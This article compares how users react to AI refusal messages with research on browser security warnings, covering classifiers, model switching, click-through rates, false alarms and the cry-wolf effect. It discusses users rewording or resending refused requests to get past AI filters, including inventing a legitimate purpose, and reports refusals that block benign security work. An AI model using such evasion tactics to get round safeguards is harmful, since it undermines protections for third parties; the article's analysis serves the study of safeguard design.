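# How users respond to AI refusal messages, and what security warning research predicts

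## How an AI refusal resembles a security warning and how it differs

An AI refusal is a reply in which an AI system declines all or part of a request. All the major chatbots refuse some requests because the companies that make them don't want to help anyone build a weapon or break into a bank. A user who gets a refusal can drop the request, send it again, reword it, or leave.

For about twenty years, web browsers have put people in a situation similar to an AI refusal. When a browser flags a site as possibly fraudulent, it stops loading the page and shows a security warning, and the user either turns back or continues. Computer scientists and psychologists have studied these decisions closely, using field data on millions of warnings. Research on how people react to AI refusals is much newer and more limited. How well the warning research predicts those reactions depends on how similar the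 two situations are.

### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can come from the AI model itself or from a separate program that checks what goes in and out of it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) distinguish safeguards built into the model from automated filters that keep text from reaching the user. Here, "filter" means either one, whichever decides that a request or an answer breaks the rules.

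Developers train AI models to decline certain requests, and a model writes this kind of refusal as an ordinary turn in the conversation. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, models should follow instructions except in categories that require "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion partly complies with the request by giving general information and leaving out the part someone could act on. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), nobody can talk the model out of a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, but users can override many defaults just by asking. For example, the model should generally insult a user who asks it to for fun.

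Refusals that models write themselves vary widely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the replies. Claude Opus 4.6 opened one of its refusals with "I'm not going to help with this." Across all the models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical or legal reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, and 1% cited a lack of ability. Every prompt was harmful, so everyday refusals may look different.

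In the second case a classifier, a program that sorts text into allowed and disallowed, stops the request before the model has produced anything or cuts off the answer partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, gives a sample notice: "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." OpenAI's help page for its GPT-5.6 models lists a shorter notice, "This content can't be shown", and adds that seeing a safety notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

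According to Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, this error generally has to do with stopping Claude from reproducing existing material and implies no judgment about whether the content is proper. Users can easily misread the notice as a judgment of their taste or morals.

A newer arrangement is to send the request to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, if a classifier in the company's apps flags a request for, say, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points), the app by default reruns the request on a less capable model. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The app blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of rerunning them. OpenAI leaves the switch to the user.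 While an extra safety check runs, the app shows the notice "You can retry with a faster model".

### Browser warnings and hard blocks

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) defines warnings as communications that alert users to take immediate action to avoid a hazard. In a browser, the hazard might be a suspected phishing site, which imitates a real site to collect passwords, or a site whose certificate (the digital credential that proves its identity) has expired.

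A passive warning, such as a change in an icon's colour, can be easy to overlook. An active warning interrupts the user. At the time of Cranor's paper, Firefox greyed out a suspected phishing page and would not load it unless the user clicked a link to override the warning. Internet Explorer had a passive phishing warning that disappeared if the user started typing, so people filling in a form could dismiss it before they saw it.

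Users could see Firefox's warning and proceed anyway, but a hard block gives them no way to proceed. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) treats the two as different kinds of intervention. A security warning identifies a risk, explains the consequences and lets people choose whether to avoid it, whereas an internet provider that blocks an address removes the risky option.

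Cranor linked the option to bypass a security warning to the risk of detection errors. She argued that if the phishing detector were accurate enough and the danger serious enough, it would arguably be better to block the site completely, but browser makers believed they had to offer an override. The user's knowledge also matters. Korka and colleagues cite guidelines from Microsoft's usable security team under which a warning should appear only if the user can realistically make a better-informed choice than the software could. For example, a user may know that a site with an expired certificate belongs to their own office.

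An AI refusal fits neither category neatly. It has no override link, so it acts as a hard block for that particular message, but the user can still type something else. In the strictest version, which Anthropic has given some Claude models, the model ends the conversation and the user cannot add to that thread. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* reports that even then the user can edit and retry earlier messages or start a new chat immediately.

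### The stages a warning must get through

Warning researchers tend to think of a warning as a message that can fail at several points. Their standard account is the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter developed for warnings of every sort, including labels on machinery and chemicals. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* describes the model as a sequence that begins when a source sends a warning through some channel to a receiver. The warning has to catch and hold the receiver's attention. The receiver then has to understand it, believe it, and feel motivated to act before their behaviour changes. A failure at any stage can stop the process, and other things happening around the receiver can interfere throughout.

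Cranor adapted the model to computer security. She added capabilities, because people sometimes understand an instruction but can't carry it out, and interference, because an attacker or a technical fault may keep the message from arriving. She also added steps for remembering a message and applying it later, which matter more for training than for pop-ups. She meant the result as a checklist for finding where a system fails, and warned against reading it as a strict sequence.

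Suppose a security engineer asks Claude Opus 5 to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, to test their own company's server. The classifier flags the request. The engineer has turned off automatic switching, so the conversation pauses.

Anthropic's own app shows the refusal notice in the conversation. When another company has built an app on Claude, that company receives the refusal as a normal response containing a code and is responsible for showing the user a sensible message. Sometimes there is no notice. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, recorded the outcry in June 2026 over Anthropic's policy of making Claude Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, on certain requests about building advanced AI models. An affected user could only have concluded that the model was bad at the task. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard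 visible.

A paused conversation is hard to miss. If the engineer had left automatic switching on, an answer would have appeared anyway, and the notice above it would have competed with that answer for the engineer's attention. A notice like that is closer to a passive warning.

The engineer can probably tell that the problem is cybersecurity, but not which words caused it. The cause may not be something they typed, because Anthropic's classifiers also check files, web search results and whatever else the model reads. Cranor thought a good warning should include specific instructions on how to avoid the hazard. OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* offers this kind of advice, suggesting that users focus on a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary exploit details, but users have to go to that page to find it.

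The engineer has good reason to believe the system has made a mistake, because the classifier lacks information the engineer has about whose server it is. Anthropic also says that harmless security work can trigger the block. Cranor expected people to take a message less seriously once it has been wrong.

AI refusals and security warnings differ most in the user's motivation to comply. A phishing warning appeals to self-interest, since the person who turns back keeps their password safe. An engineer who gives up after an AI refusal gains nothing and is delayed.

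*Capability and behaviour.* Users need no skill to give up after a refusal, but they need some to reword the request or to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which exists for people with a legitimate defensive purpose. The right behaviour is also less obvious than it is with a security warning. A phishing warning has worked if the user closes the page, whereas the company's server may stay vulnerable if the engineer abandons the test.

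Cranor limited her framework mainly to people who mean no harm, including those who don't care about security, and suggested other methods for analysing attackers. AI refusals go to both attackers and people who mean no harm, and the text of the request is often the only evidence for telling them apart.

### Who bears the risk, and who decides

*Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, says that such warnings are meant to protect users and their computers. AI refusals are often meant to protect other people. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* justifies the blocks on that model by saying that users could create large-scale cyberattacks or bioweapons. But a security warning can also protect other people, since a hijacked computer can attack their machines, and a model that declines to give instructions for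 self-harm is protecting the person who asked.

| | Browser security warning | AI refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Usually the user | Often a third party; sometimes the user, as with self-harm |
| Who makes the decision | The user, if the warning is bypassable | The filter |
| Is there a "proceed" button? | Yes, unless it is a hard block | Not for the refused answer; some products offer a retry on a weaker model |
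| Does the same input give the same result? | Mostly, until the site or the browser's information about it changes | Often, but the user can't count on it |
| Can the user reword? | No; the address is what it is | Yes, without limit |
| What does another attempt cost? | A click | A new message, and for some developers a fee |

AI refusals can be inconsistent because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a borderline request can get an answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. The filters also change. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a newsletter article from June 2026, reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. A few days later, the same question got a normal answer. Dai and colleagues had models repeat passages from Wikipedia every two weeks and found that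 GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text increased substantially in August 2025, with no announcement from OpenAI.

Two users can also send the same words and get different results, depending on each account's recent requests. On GPT-5.6, a run of recent biology or cybersecurity requests that OpenAI's systems considered risky could temporarily trigger extra checks on everything the account sent, including requests about other subjects.

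### Rewording and resending in place of a button

Researchers measure the effect of a bypassable warning by its click-through rate, the share of warnings after which the user proceeds. AI refusals have no click to count, and the closest equivalents are resending the request more or less unchanged and rephrasing it.

A chatbot user who resends a refused request may be mistaking the refusal for a temporary fault, as some people did with browser warnings. Cranor describes participants in a phishing experiment who had never heard of phishing. They trusted the email that had sent them to the fake site, mistook the warning for a temporary fault, and kept clicking the link. This did them no harm, because each click brought up the warning again and they never reached the site. Resending a request to a chatbot, however, can get it answered.

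Trying again after a refusal can also fail for reasons unrelated to the request's merits. Anthropic tells developers that refusals will continue unless they remove or rephrase the refused turn. Repeated attempts may also cost money, whereas browser makers have never charged users for clicking through a warning. Anthropic charges developers for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does so only in categories where it measures few false alarms.

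Rephrasing a refused request is less like clicking through a security warning. Someone who clicks through a phishing warning reaches the page it warned about, but someone who rewords a request may end up asking for something else. If an engineer stops asking for an exploit and asks how to patch the flaw instead, the filter hasn't failed when the second message gets an answer. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* suggests rephrasing the question or adding context about a legitimate use. OpenAI suggests a narrower request if the original was allowed, though it cautions that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed. Counting every rephrased request as a click-through would therefore include people who were following the companies' advice.

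The closest equivalent to a real "proceed" button is the option Anthropic gives users who have turned automatic switching off to send the same message to a less capable model. The parallel is loose because the weaker model has its own safety systems and may also refuse. If it answers, the user still doesn't get the stronger model's abilities, which are what the company wanted to withhold. But one participant in the phishing study reasoned that since the browser let them continue to the site, "it couldn't be that bad", and a retry button on a refusal could plausibly give the same impression.

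### What a user's reaction can mean

Research on browser warnings mostly divides people into those who heed a warning, giving up the action because of the message, and those who proceed. People can respond to an AI refusal in more ways, and each response can be innocent or less so.

| Reaction | Innocent version | Less innocent version |
|---|---|---|
| Heeding: giving up the request because of the message | The user sees that the request was a bad idea | An attacker gives up for now, having learned what the filter catches |
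| Resend: sending the same request again | The user takes the refusal for a glitch | The user is betting on a different result |
| Rephrasing: rewording the request | The user explains a legitimate purpose | The user invents one, or disguises the request |
| Abandonment: ending the conversation or leaving the service | The user has lost interest or run out of time | The user has gone to look for the material elsewhere |
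| Displacement: getting the refused material from another source | A student finds the answer in a textbook | A criminal gets working malware from a model with weaker safeguards |

Evasion is rephrasing or resending a request to obtain what the filter is meant to withhold. The definition depends on the user's purpose, which the system can't observe. OpenAI concedes that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or intent. If our engineer replies "this is my own company's server", that is a clarification, but someone breaking into another company's server can type the same sentence. Programmes that verify users try to solve this by checking who someone is outside the conversation, where a well-chosen phrase is less likely to help.

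When a user heeds a refusal, that response is also hard to interpret. Designers of security warnings want users to heed them, because the warnings mostly concern real dangers to the person reading them. The people who give up after an AI refusal, however, may well include those with a legitimate need and little patience, while someone determined to cause harm has a strong reason to try again.

When a user abandons a conversation after a refusal, the company can't tell from its logs whether the user stopped there or asked another company's model the same question.

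## How often people heed browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) counted what people did after 25 million real browser warnings. People usually heeded five of the six kinds of warning studied and usually clicked through the sixth. For years, many security experts had assumed that people ignore warnings. McGraw and Felten wrote in a 1999 book that a user who has to choose between security and dancing pigs will pick the pigs every time. Small laboratory experiments had also seemed to support this assumption.

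### The laboratory experiments

Many of the early experiments dealt with certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity. In 2006, as Akhawe and Felt recount, Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people to tell real websites from fakes and showed them a certificate warning on the last site. Fifteen of them quickly clicked through without reading it. Only one participant could later tell the researchers what the warning said, even though everyone knew they were supposed to look for signs of fraud.

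In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people who were looking up information online. On a bank's website, 90% of Firefox 2 users clicked through, as did 55% of Firefox 3 users, who saw a new warning, and 90% of Internet Explorer 7 users. On a university library's site, where people had less to lose, the rates were higher, at 95%, 60% and 100%. In an earlier online survey of 409 people by the same team, fewer than half said they would continue to the site if they saw these warnings.

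People heeded phishing warnings more often, provided that the warnings interrupted them. Cranor, whose framework separates active warnings from passive ones, had tested both kinds in *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008). The researchers told 60 people in Pittsburgh that they were taking part in a study of online shopping. They bought paper clips on Amazon and cheap electronics on eBay, using their own credit cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent them an email that appeared to come from the shop and said the order would be cancelled unless they followed a link. All but two followed at least one of these links, which led to fake login pages. What they saw next depended on their browser.

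| What the participant saw | Participants | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's active warning | 20 | 0 (0%) |
| Internet Explorer's active warning | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Internet Explorer's passive warning | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| No warning | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The passive warning worked no better than no warning, though ten people per group may have been too few to detect a modest benefit. If chatbot users also overlook a notice that the model has switched, the company can't treat what they do next as a reaction to the refusal.

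Both active warnings stopped the page and asked for a decision, so interruption alone can't explain why Firefox's worked so much better. Half of the people who got Internet Explorer's active warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group, and participants who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. Internet Explorer used a similar screen for certificate problems, which are often harmless. "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant said. But participants used the browser they already had, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

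The people who heeded the warnings often misunderstood what had happened. About a third of them believed that leaving the site would cancel their order, which means they still thought the email was real, but they followed the warning anyway.

### Why laboratories can mislead

Participants in an experiment may assume that a university won't let them be harmed, and they usually want to finish the task they are being paid for. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the 2009 certificate experiment with a more representative group and again got high click-through rates on the bank's site, 80% in Firefox 3.5 and 72% in Internet Explorer 7. They then asked participants why, and according to Akhawe and Felt, 46% said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues concluded that the setting had inflated their results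 and suspected the same of similar studies.

That conclusion relies on what participants said afterwards, and they may have used the laboratory setting to excuse a risky choice. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) provides more direct evidence. The researchers asked 67 customers of one bank to do online banking tasks in a Harvard classroom building. One group logged into their own accounts. The rest played a doctor and used a test account, and about half of these role players also read a paragraph saying that the doctor wanted to keep his password safe.

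The researchers made the bank's login page look more suspicious each time. First they removed the signs of a secure connection, such as the padlock. Next they removed the picture that each customer had chosen to help them recognise the bank's real page. Finally they replaced the page with a warning, copied from Internet Explorer 7, which recommended closing the site. (The connection was secure throughout, because the ethical rules allowed the researchers to make people feel less safe than they were but never the reverse.)

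Nobody reacted to the missing padlock. All 63 people whose behaviour the researchers could confirm entered their passwords, and 58 of 60 did so after the picture had gone. The warning page stopped almost half of the participants, but the results differed by group:

| Group | Entered their password despite the warning page |
|---|---|
| Using their own account | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Playing the doctor | 10 of 18 (56%) |
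| Playing the doctor, told that he cared about security | 12 of 17 (71%) |

Role players were less careful than people using their own accounts, presumably because the money wasn't theirs. When Schechter and colleagues scored each person across all three tests, the difference between the own-account group and all the role players combined was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the difference between the own-account group and the first group of role players alone was not. Telling role players that the doctor cared about security had no detectable benefit.

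Even 36% may be too high for people with something to lose. The researchers excluded three people from the own-account group who said they had entered their passwords but whose computers showed no sign of it. They may have heeded the warning. Another three people did not take part because they were unwilling to expose their bank details, and they might well have been among the most careful.

### Twenty-five million real warnings

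Akhawe and Felt got around these problems by measuring what people did on their own computers. Felt worked at Google and Akhawe was an intern at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Both companies' browsers collect usage data, called telemetry, from people who have agreed to share it. The researchers used this data to count how often users saw a bypassable warning, how often they clicked through and how often they left. If bypassing a warning took several clicks, they counted a click-through only when the user completed all of them. The data covered 25,405,944 warnings, nearly all of them from May and June 2013.

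| Warning | Firefox click-through rate | Chrome click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% (2.0 million warnings) | 23.2% (5.9 million) |
| Phishing | 9.1% (90,000) | 18.0% (381,000) |
| Certificate | 33.0% (11,000) | 70.2% (16.4 million) |

Whether clicking through a warning is a mistake depends on the type of warning. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list of dangerous sites that had very few errors, so the ideal click-through rate for those was close to zero. Certificate warnings are harder to judge because many come from badly configured servers, and neither the browser nor the researchers could tell these apart from real attacks. Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate for certificate warnings therefore probably includes some sensible decisions.

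These rates are mostly much lower than the laboratory ones, partly because browser makers had replaced many of the old warnings by 2013, in some cases because of the experiments. The fairest comparison is with the certificate warning in Firefox 3 and 3.5, which had the same layout as the 2013 version but different wording. Laboratory participants clicked through the older warning 55% to 80% of the time, while users in the field clicked through the 2013 version 33% of the time. Akhawe and Felt attribute some of that difference to laboratory bias, though the new wording may also have helped. But Chrome's rate of 70.2% is similar to the laboratory rates, so the laboratory studies weren't wrong about every warning.

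The Firefox certificate rate is the least reliable number in the table. Firefox sometimes shows a certificate warning inside a frame (a section of a page that loads content from elsewhere), where people can easily miss it. The click-through rate was 4.3% when the researchers counted every warning, but 33.0% when they counted only warnings that filled the whole tab. The 33.0% figure comes from a fairly small number of warnings shown to people testing a pre-release version, because the corrected measurement had not yet reached ordinary users. Anyone measuring reactions to AI refusals will have a similar problem if a model triggers a filter partway through a long automated task and the user never sees the notice.

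The participants were not a random sample either, since only about 1% of Firefox users had agreed to share their data. Akhawe and Felt suspected that these users care less about privacy and click through warnings more readily than others, in which case the true clickthrough rates would be even lower.

### Why Chrome's certificate warning did so badly

Chrome users were about twice as likely as Firefox users to click through a certificate warning. This could be because the warnings looked different. Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. To test this, the Chrome team showed Firefox's warning in Chrome. In slides about the team's experiments, Felt gives click-through rates of 68% for Chrome's own warning, 56% for Firefox's warning in Chrome and 33% for Firefox's warning in Firefox. The slides also show 47%, with a question mark, next to the 56%. Depending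 on which figure is right, the warning's appearance accounts for about a third or three-fifths of the gap.

Another part of the gap may come from warnings that the click-through rates exclude. Chrome had a list of important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, where users couldn't click through a certificate warning. Such hard blocks made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only 1% of Firefox's. If people are especially careful on sites like PayPal, Chrome's rate omits many warnings that its users would have heeded. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap, but only if nobody would have clicked through on those sites.

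The browsers also differed in how long they stored a user's decision to proceed. Firefox stored it permanently by default, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit, so a Chrome user who often visited one faulty site could add many click-throughs to the total. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt found four different policies among eight major browsers, so comparing click-through rates across browsers is risky.

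Akhawe and Felt doubted two other explanations for the gap between the browsers. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to bypass and Chrome's took one, but they saw little sign that the extra clicks deterred people. They also doubted that Chrome attracted people who take more risks, because that should have produced equally large gaps for malware and phishing warnings. Those gaps were smaller, at 16 and 9 percentage points.

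### Differences between errors and between users

How often Chrome users clicked through a certificate warning depended on the problem it described. They clicked through 81.8% of warnings about a certificate from an issuer the browser didn't trust, 62.8% of those about a certificate for a different web address, and 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to load without a warning, whereas visitors to a site with an untrusted issuer see the warning every time and come to expect it.

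Untrusted issuers may just be more common on sites where little is at stake. Akhawe and Felt argue against this because Firefox users showed no such pattern. In the last step of Firefox's warning, between 80% and 88% of people confirmed that they wanted to proceed, whichever of the common errors they had encountered. This argument isn't very strong, because everyone who reached that step had already clicked past the main warning, and most had probably made up their minds.

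At least some users were thinking about what they were doing. They turned off Firefox's option to permanently remember their decision 21.3% of the time, as if they wanted to visit the site once but didn't trust it. People who left also took longer than people who proceeded. Among Chrome users who saw a certificate warning, 47% of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds.

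Users rarely opened the extra information in browser warnings. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no one in the Firefox data opened the "Technical Details" section. If chatbot users behave the same way, few will see the advice on OpenAI's help page.

Technically skilled people may be the least likely to heed warnings. The researchers couldn't measure skill, so they treated using Linux or an early test version of a browser as a rough sign of it. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. People using the earliest test version of Chrome clicked through 54.8% of its malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for users of the standard version.

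Some Linux users might have ignored malware warnings because little malware targets Linux, but Linux gives no protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users might feel more confident in their computers' security, be curious about the blocked site, or feel patronised. Egelman and colleagues saw a similar trend among Internet Explorer users in their earlier experiment, but not among Firefox users, who all heeded the warning.

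The pattern has exceptions. Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did, and people testing the earliest pre-release version of Firefox clicked through its malware warnings about as often as other Firefox users. Some samples were also small. The 34.8% figure, for example, comes from only 112 warnings.

### What people say when asked on the spot

Telemetry records what people did but not why. *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just encountered a real warning, and asked them why they had or hadn't heeded it.

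There were many reasons, and they varied with the situation. Older studies tended to point to one main problem. In the phishing experiment, for instance, all but three of the people who ignored a warning said they hadn't trusted it, and many of them had seen something similar before. Reeder and colleagues found no single dominant problem in modern warnings, and they specifically ruled out habituation as one. They concluded that further progress would require clearing up a range of smaller, context-specific misunderstandings.

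People don't always know why they did something, and those who answer a survey may be more thoughtful than those who don't. But these answers are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, because the respondents had just made a real decision that could affect their own computers. The answers also give some reason to doubt that AI companies will find one change to a refusal notice that works for everybody.

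### What this means for predicting reactions to refusals

The warning research gives mixed evidence on how well a company could learn how people react to refusals by asking them. In the 2009 survey, fewer than half of the respondents said they would proceed, while more than half of the laboratory participants did. The laboratory setting probably inflated that rate, so the gap is not clear evidence that survey respondents overstated their caution. The survey result was closer than the laboratory result to the 33% that Akhawe and Felt later measured in Firefox, but the rate they measured in Chrome was much higher than the survey suggested.

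Interviews have also been misleading about who proceeds past warnings. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked 20 people about a certificate warning on a bank's site. Advanced users said they wouldn't click through, while novices said they would. In field data, people who showed signs of technical skill often clicked through more than others, although those data covered all kinds of sites, not just banks.

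Paying people to play a role can also bias the results, and for refusals it's hard to know in which direction. Schechter's role players took more risks than the people using their own accounts because the danger belonged to an imaginary doctor. In a refusal study, role players would mainly lack a real need for the answer. Someone pretending to be a security engineer who needs an exploit has no server to protect and no deadline, so they might give up sooner than a real engineer would. Or they might try harder because the researcher asked them to finish the task. It would be better to observe people who made the request for their own reasons.

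Averages can also mislead. The click-through rate across all the warnings in the Akhawe and Felt table is about 53%, but none of the six types of warning had a rate close to that. The average mostly reflects Chrome's certificate warning, which accounts for about two-thirds of the data. If Chrome had shown fewer certificate warnings, the average would have fallen sharply even if users had behaved the same way.

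A single figure for how often users try again after an AI refusal would have the same problem. It would combine people asking how to make a bomb with engineers testing their own servers, and it would change whenever the mix of requests changed. Cybersecurity filters probably stop many technically skilled people. If those users treat refusals the way some of them treat browser warnings, they will try again more often than the average user, whether or not they mean harm.

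The click-through rates also leave out the hard block, the browser message most like a refusal. Akhawe and Felt counted how often browsers showed hard blocks but did not report what people did next. For bypassable warnings, the telemetry recorded when someone left, but not whether they gave up on the site or opened it in another browser.

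## False alarms and the belief that the block is a mistake

Click-through rates measure whether people proceeded past a warning, but not whether they believed it. In the C-HIP model, belief is a separate stage, and someone can read and understand a warning and still decide that it's wrong. That is sometimes reasonable. People can judge a warning by how often similar ones have been right and by what they already know about the site or the request, and both may suggest that the warning is mistaken.

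### The case for ignoring certificate warnings

Security experts often put ignored warnings down to laziness or ignorance. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that the users were behaving rationally. Security advice takes up a little of everyone's time, but it helps only the few people who would otherwise have become victims. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that a piece of advice does more harm than good unless

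ΔCost < Δp × H

Here ΔCost is the effort of following the advice, Δp is the amount by which it lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so even advice that stopped the attack completely would be worth following only if it took less than about a second a day.

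Certificate warnings were especially prone to false alarms. Phishing sites rarely used certificates at the time, because browsers warned users about faulty certificates but not about missing ones. The warnings users saw almost always came from legitimate sites with expired certificates or similar faults. Herley concluded that "to a good approximation, 100% of certificate errors are false positives", and he knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anybody from harm.

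Herley also thought that experts describe the worst case, such as a thief emptying a bank account, while users respond to what happens on average. If a fraction p of users fall victim each year, the worst case is 1/p times as bad as the average. He put p at 0.0037 for phishing, which makes the worst case about 270 times as bad as the average, and at roughly zero for certificate errors.

He objected that experts treated users' time as if it had no value. He still thought that much security advice had some benefit, and he didn't want browsers to give up certificates.

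### Replies to Herley

Two years later, a certificate warning exposed a real attack. Claburn (2011), in *Gmail Attack Highlights Web Insecurity*, reported that someone calling himself "Alibo", who said he lived in Iran, had posted on Google's help forum about a Chrome warning that Gmail's certificate was fake. Intruders had broken into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created fraudulent certificates. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), DigiNotar kept the break-in secret until after the forum post, and there was credible evidence that someone had intercepted the Gmail traffic of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.

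One attack among a huge number of false alarms doesn't change the false alarm rate much, but it can cause a kind of harm Herley didn't count. He measured harm in money and hours, and neither is a good measure of what an activist loses when someone reads their email.

Attacks may also be rare partly because of the warnings. Herley himself wrote that attackers went without certificates to avoid triggering a warning. If everybody ignored the warnings, attackers would have less reason to avoid them, so a warning could be useful even if every one users saw was a false alarm. An AI filter could likewise deter requests from people who expect a refusal.

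Users also rejected the warnings less than Herley supposed. In Akhawe and Felt's telemetry, Firefox users heeded about two-thirds of full-page certificate warnings, even though many of them were probably false.

Later measurements mostly support his premise that false alarms are very common. *Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe* (Akhawe, Amann and colleagues, 2013) found that 1.54% of 3.9 billion secure connections, made by about 300,000 people over nine months, would trigger a false warning. However, the researchers assumed that every certificate they saw was genuine, so they couldn't have detected an attack. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) estimated that Chrome users saw hundreds of millions of spurious certificate warnings a month. The researchers couldn't rule out attacks either, because an attacker who controls the network can stop the browser from reporting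 the attack.

Both teams concluded that browser makers should get rid of the false alarms and keep the warnings. Acer and colleagues found that more than half the errors came from the user's device or network, not from the website. A common cause was a computer clock set to the wrong date, which makes a valid certificate look expired. A message about the clock would help that user more than a warning about attackers. The team expected four such changes to replace about a quarter of Chrome's certificate warnings.

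Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*, tested how rationally people behave when they know the risk. They gave each of 150 online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 in real money, and told them that a simulated hacker had a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of emptying it. Workers could reduce the risk by turning on two-factor authentication, which required typing in a code from their phone at every login. About half made the choice that paid best, counting the value of their time. People facing the highest risk chose well far more often than people facing the lowest, and many people repeated their first decision when they played again. Herley's account of users as rational therefore seems to fit about half of people, at least when they are told the odds, which browser warnings and AI refusals usually don't state.

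When an AI refuses a request because it could endanger other people, H in Herley's formula is close to zero for the user, though it may be very large for everyone else. The user then has no selfish reason to heed the refusal, and can be acting rationally by rewording the request even when the company is right to refuse it.

### The cry-wolf effect

Designers of safety alarms usually prefer a false alarm to a missed emergency. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that they set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation from normal, and that most of these alarms are false. People who experience many false alarms may trust the system less and then respond more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

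In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

Probability matching leads to more mistakes than always choosing the response that is right more often. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 25% are true, ignoring them all is right 75% of the time and matching is again right 62.5% of the time. This comparison treats a missed alarm and a needless response as equally bad.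 If a missed alarm could kill someone, it might be best to respond every time even when most alarms are false.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), a study of security analysts, cites evidence that people who can't check whether an alarm is true tend to either obey every alarm or ignore them all, because this saves time.

The cry-wolf effect doesn't appear in every experiment either. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports that drivers ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. It also cites driving-simulator studies in which people complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had stopped relying on the system coped better when it missed a hazard.

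In many alarm experiments, participants can find out whether an alarm was true, but chatbot users get less reliable feedback about refusals. A user who rewords a refused request and gets an answer will probably conclude that the refusal was a mistake, even though it may have been correct and the filter may have missed the reworded request. Successful rewording could therefore make a filter seem less accurate than it is.

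### A correct warning about a trusted site

People also disbelieve warnings that are nearly always right, such as Chrome's malware warning. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014), in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, suspected that users trusted familiar sites more than they trusted the browser. This trust can be misplaced, because hackers sometimes take over legitimate sites to spread malware.

The researchers analysed 3,875,758 malware warnings that Chrome showed over four weeks in early 2014. Users clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites in their browsing history and 13.1% of warnings about sites that were new to them. The daily rate ranged from 9% to 17% for new sites and from 16% to 54% for familiar sites, and the researchers couldn't explain why the rate for familiar sites varied so much more. Days with a larger share of warnings about familiar sites did not have higher click-through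 rates overall.

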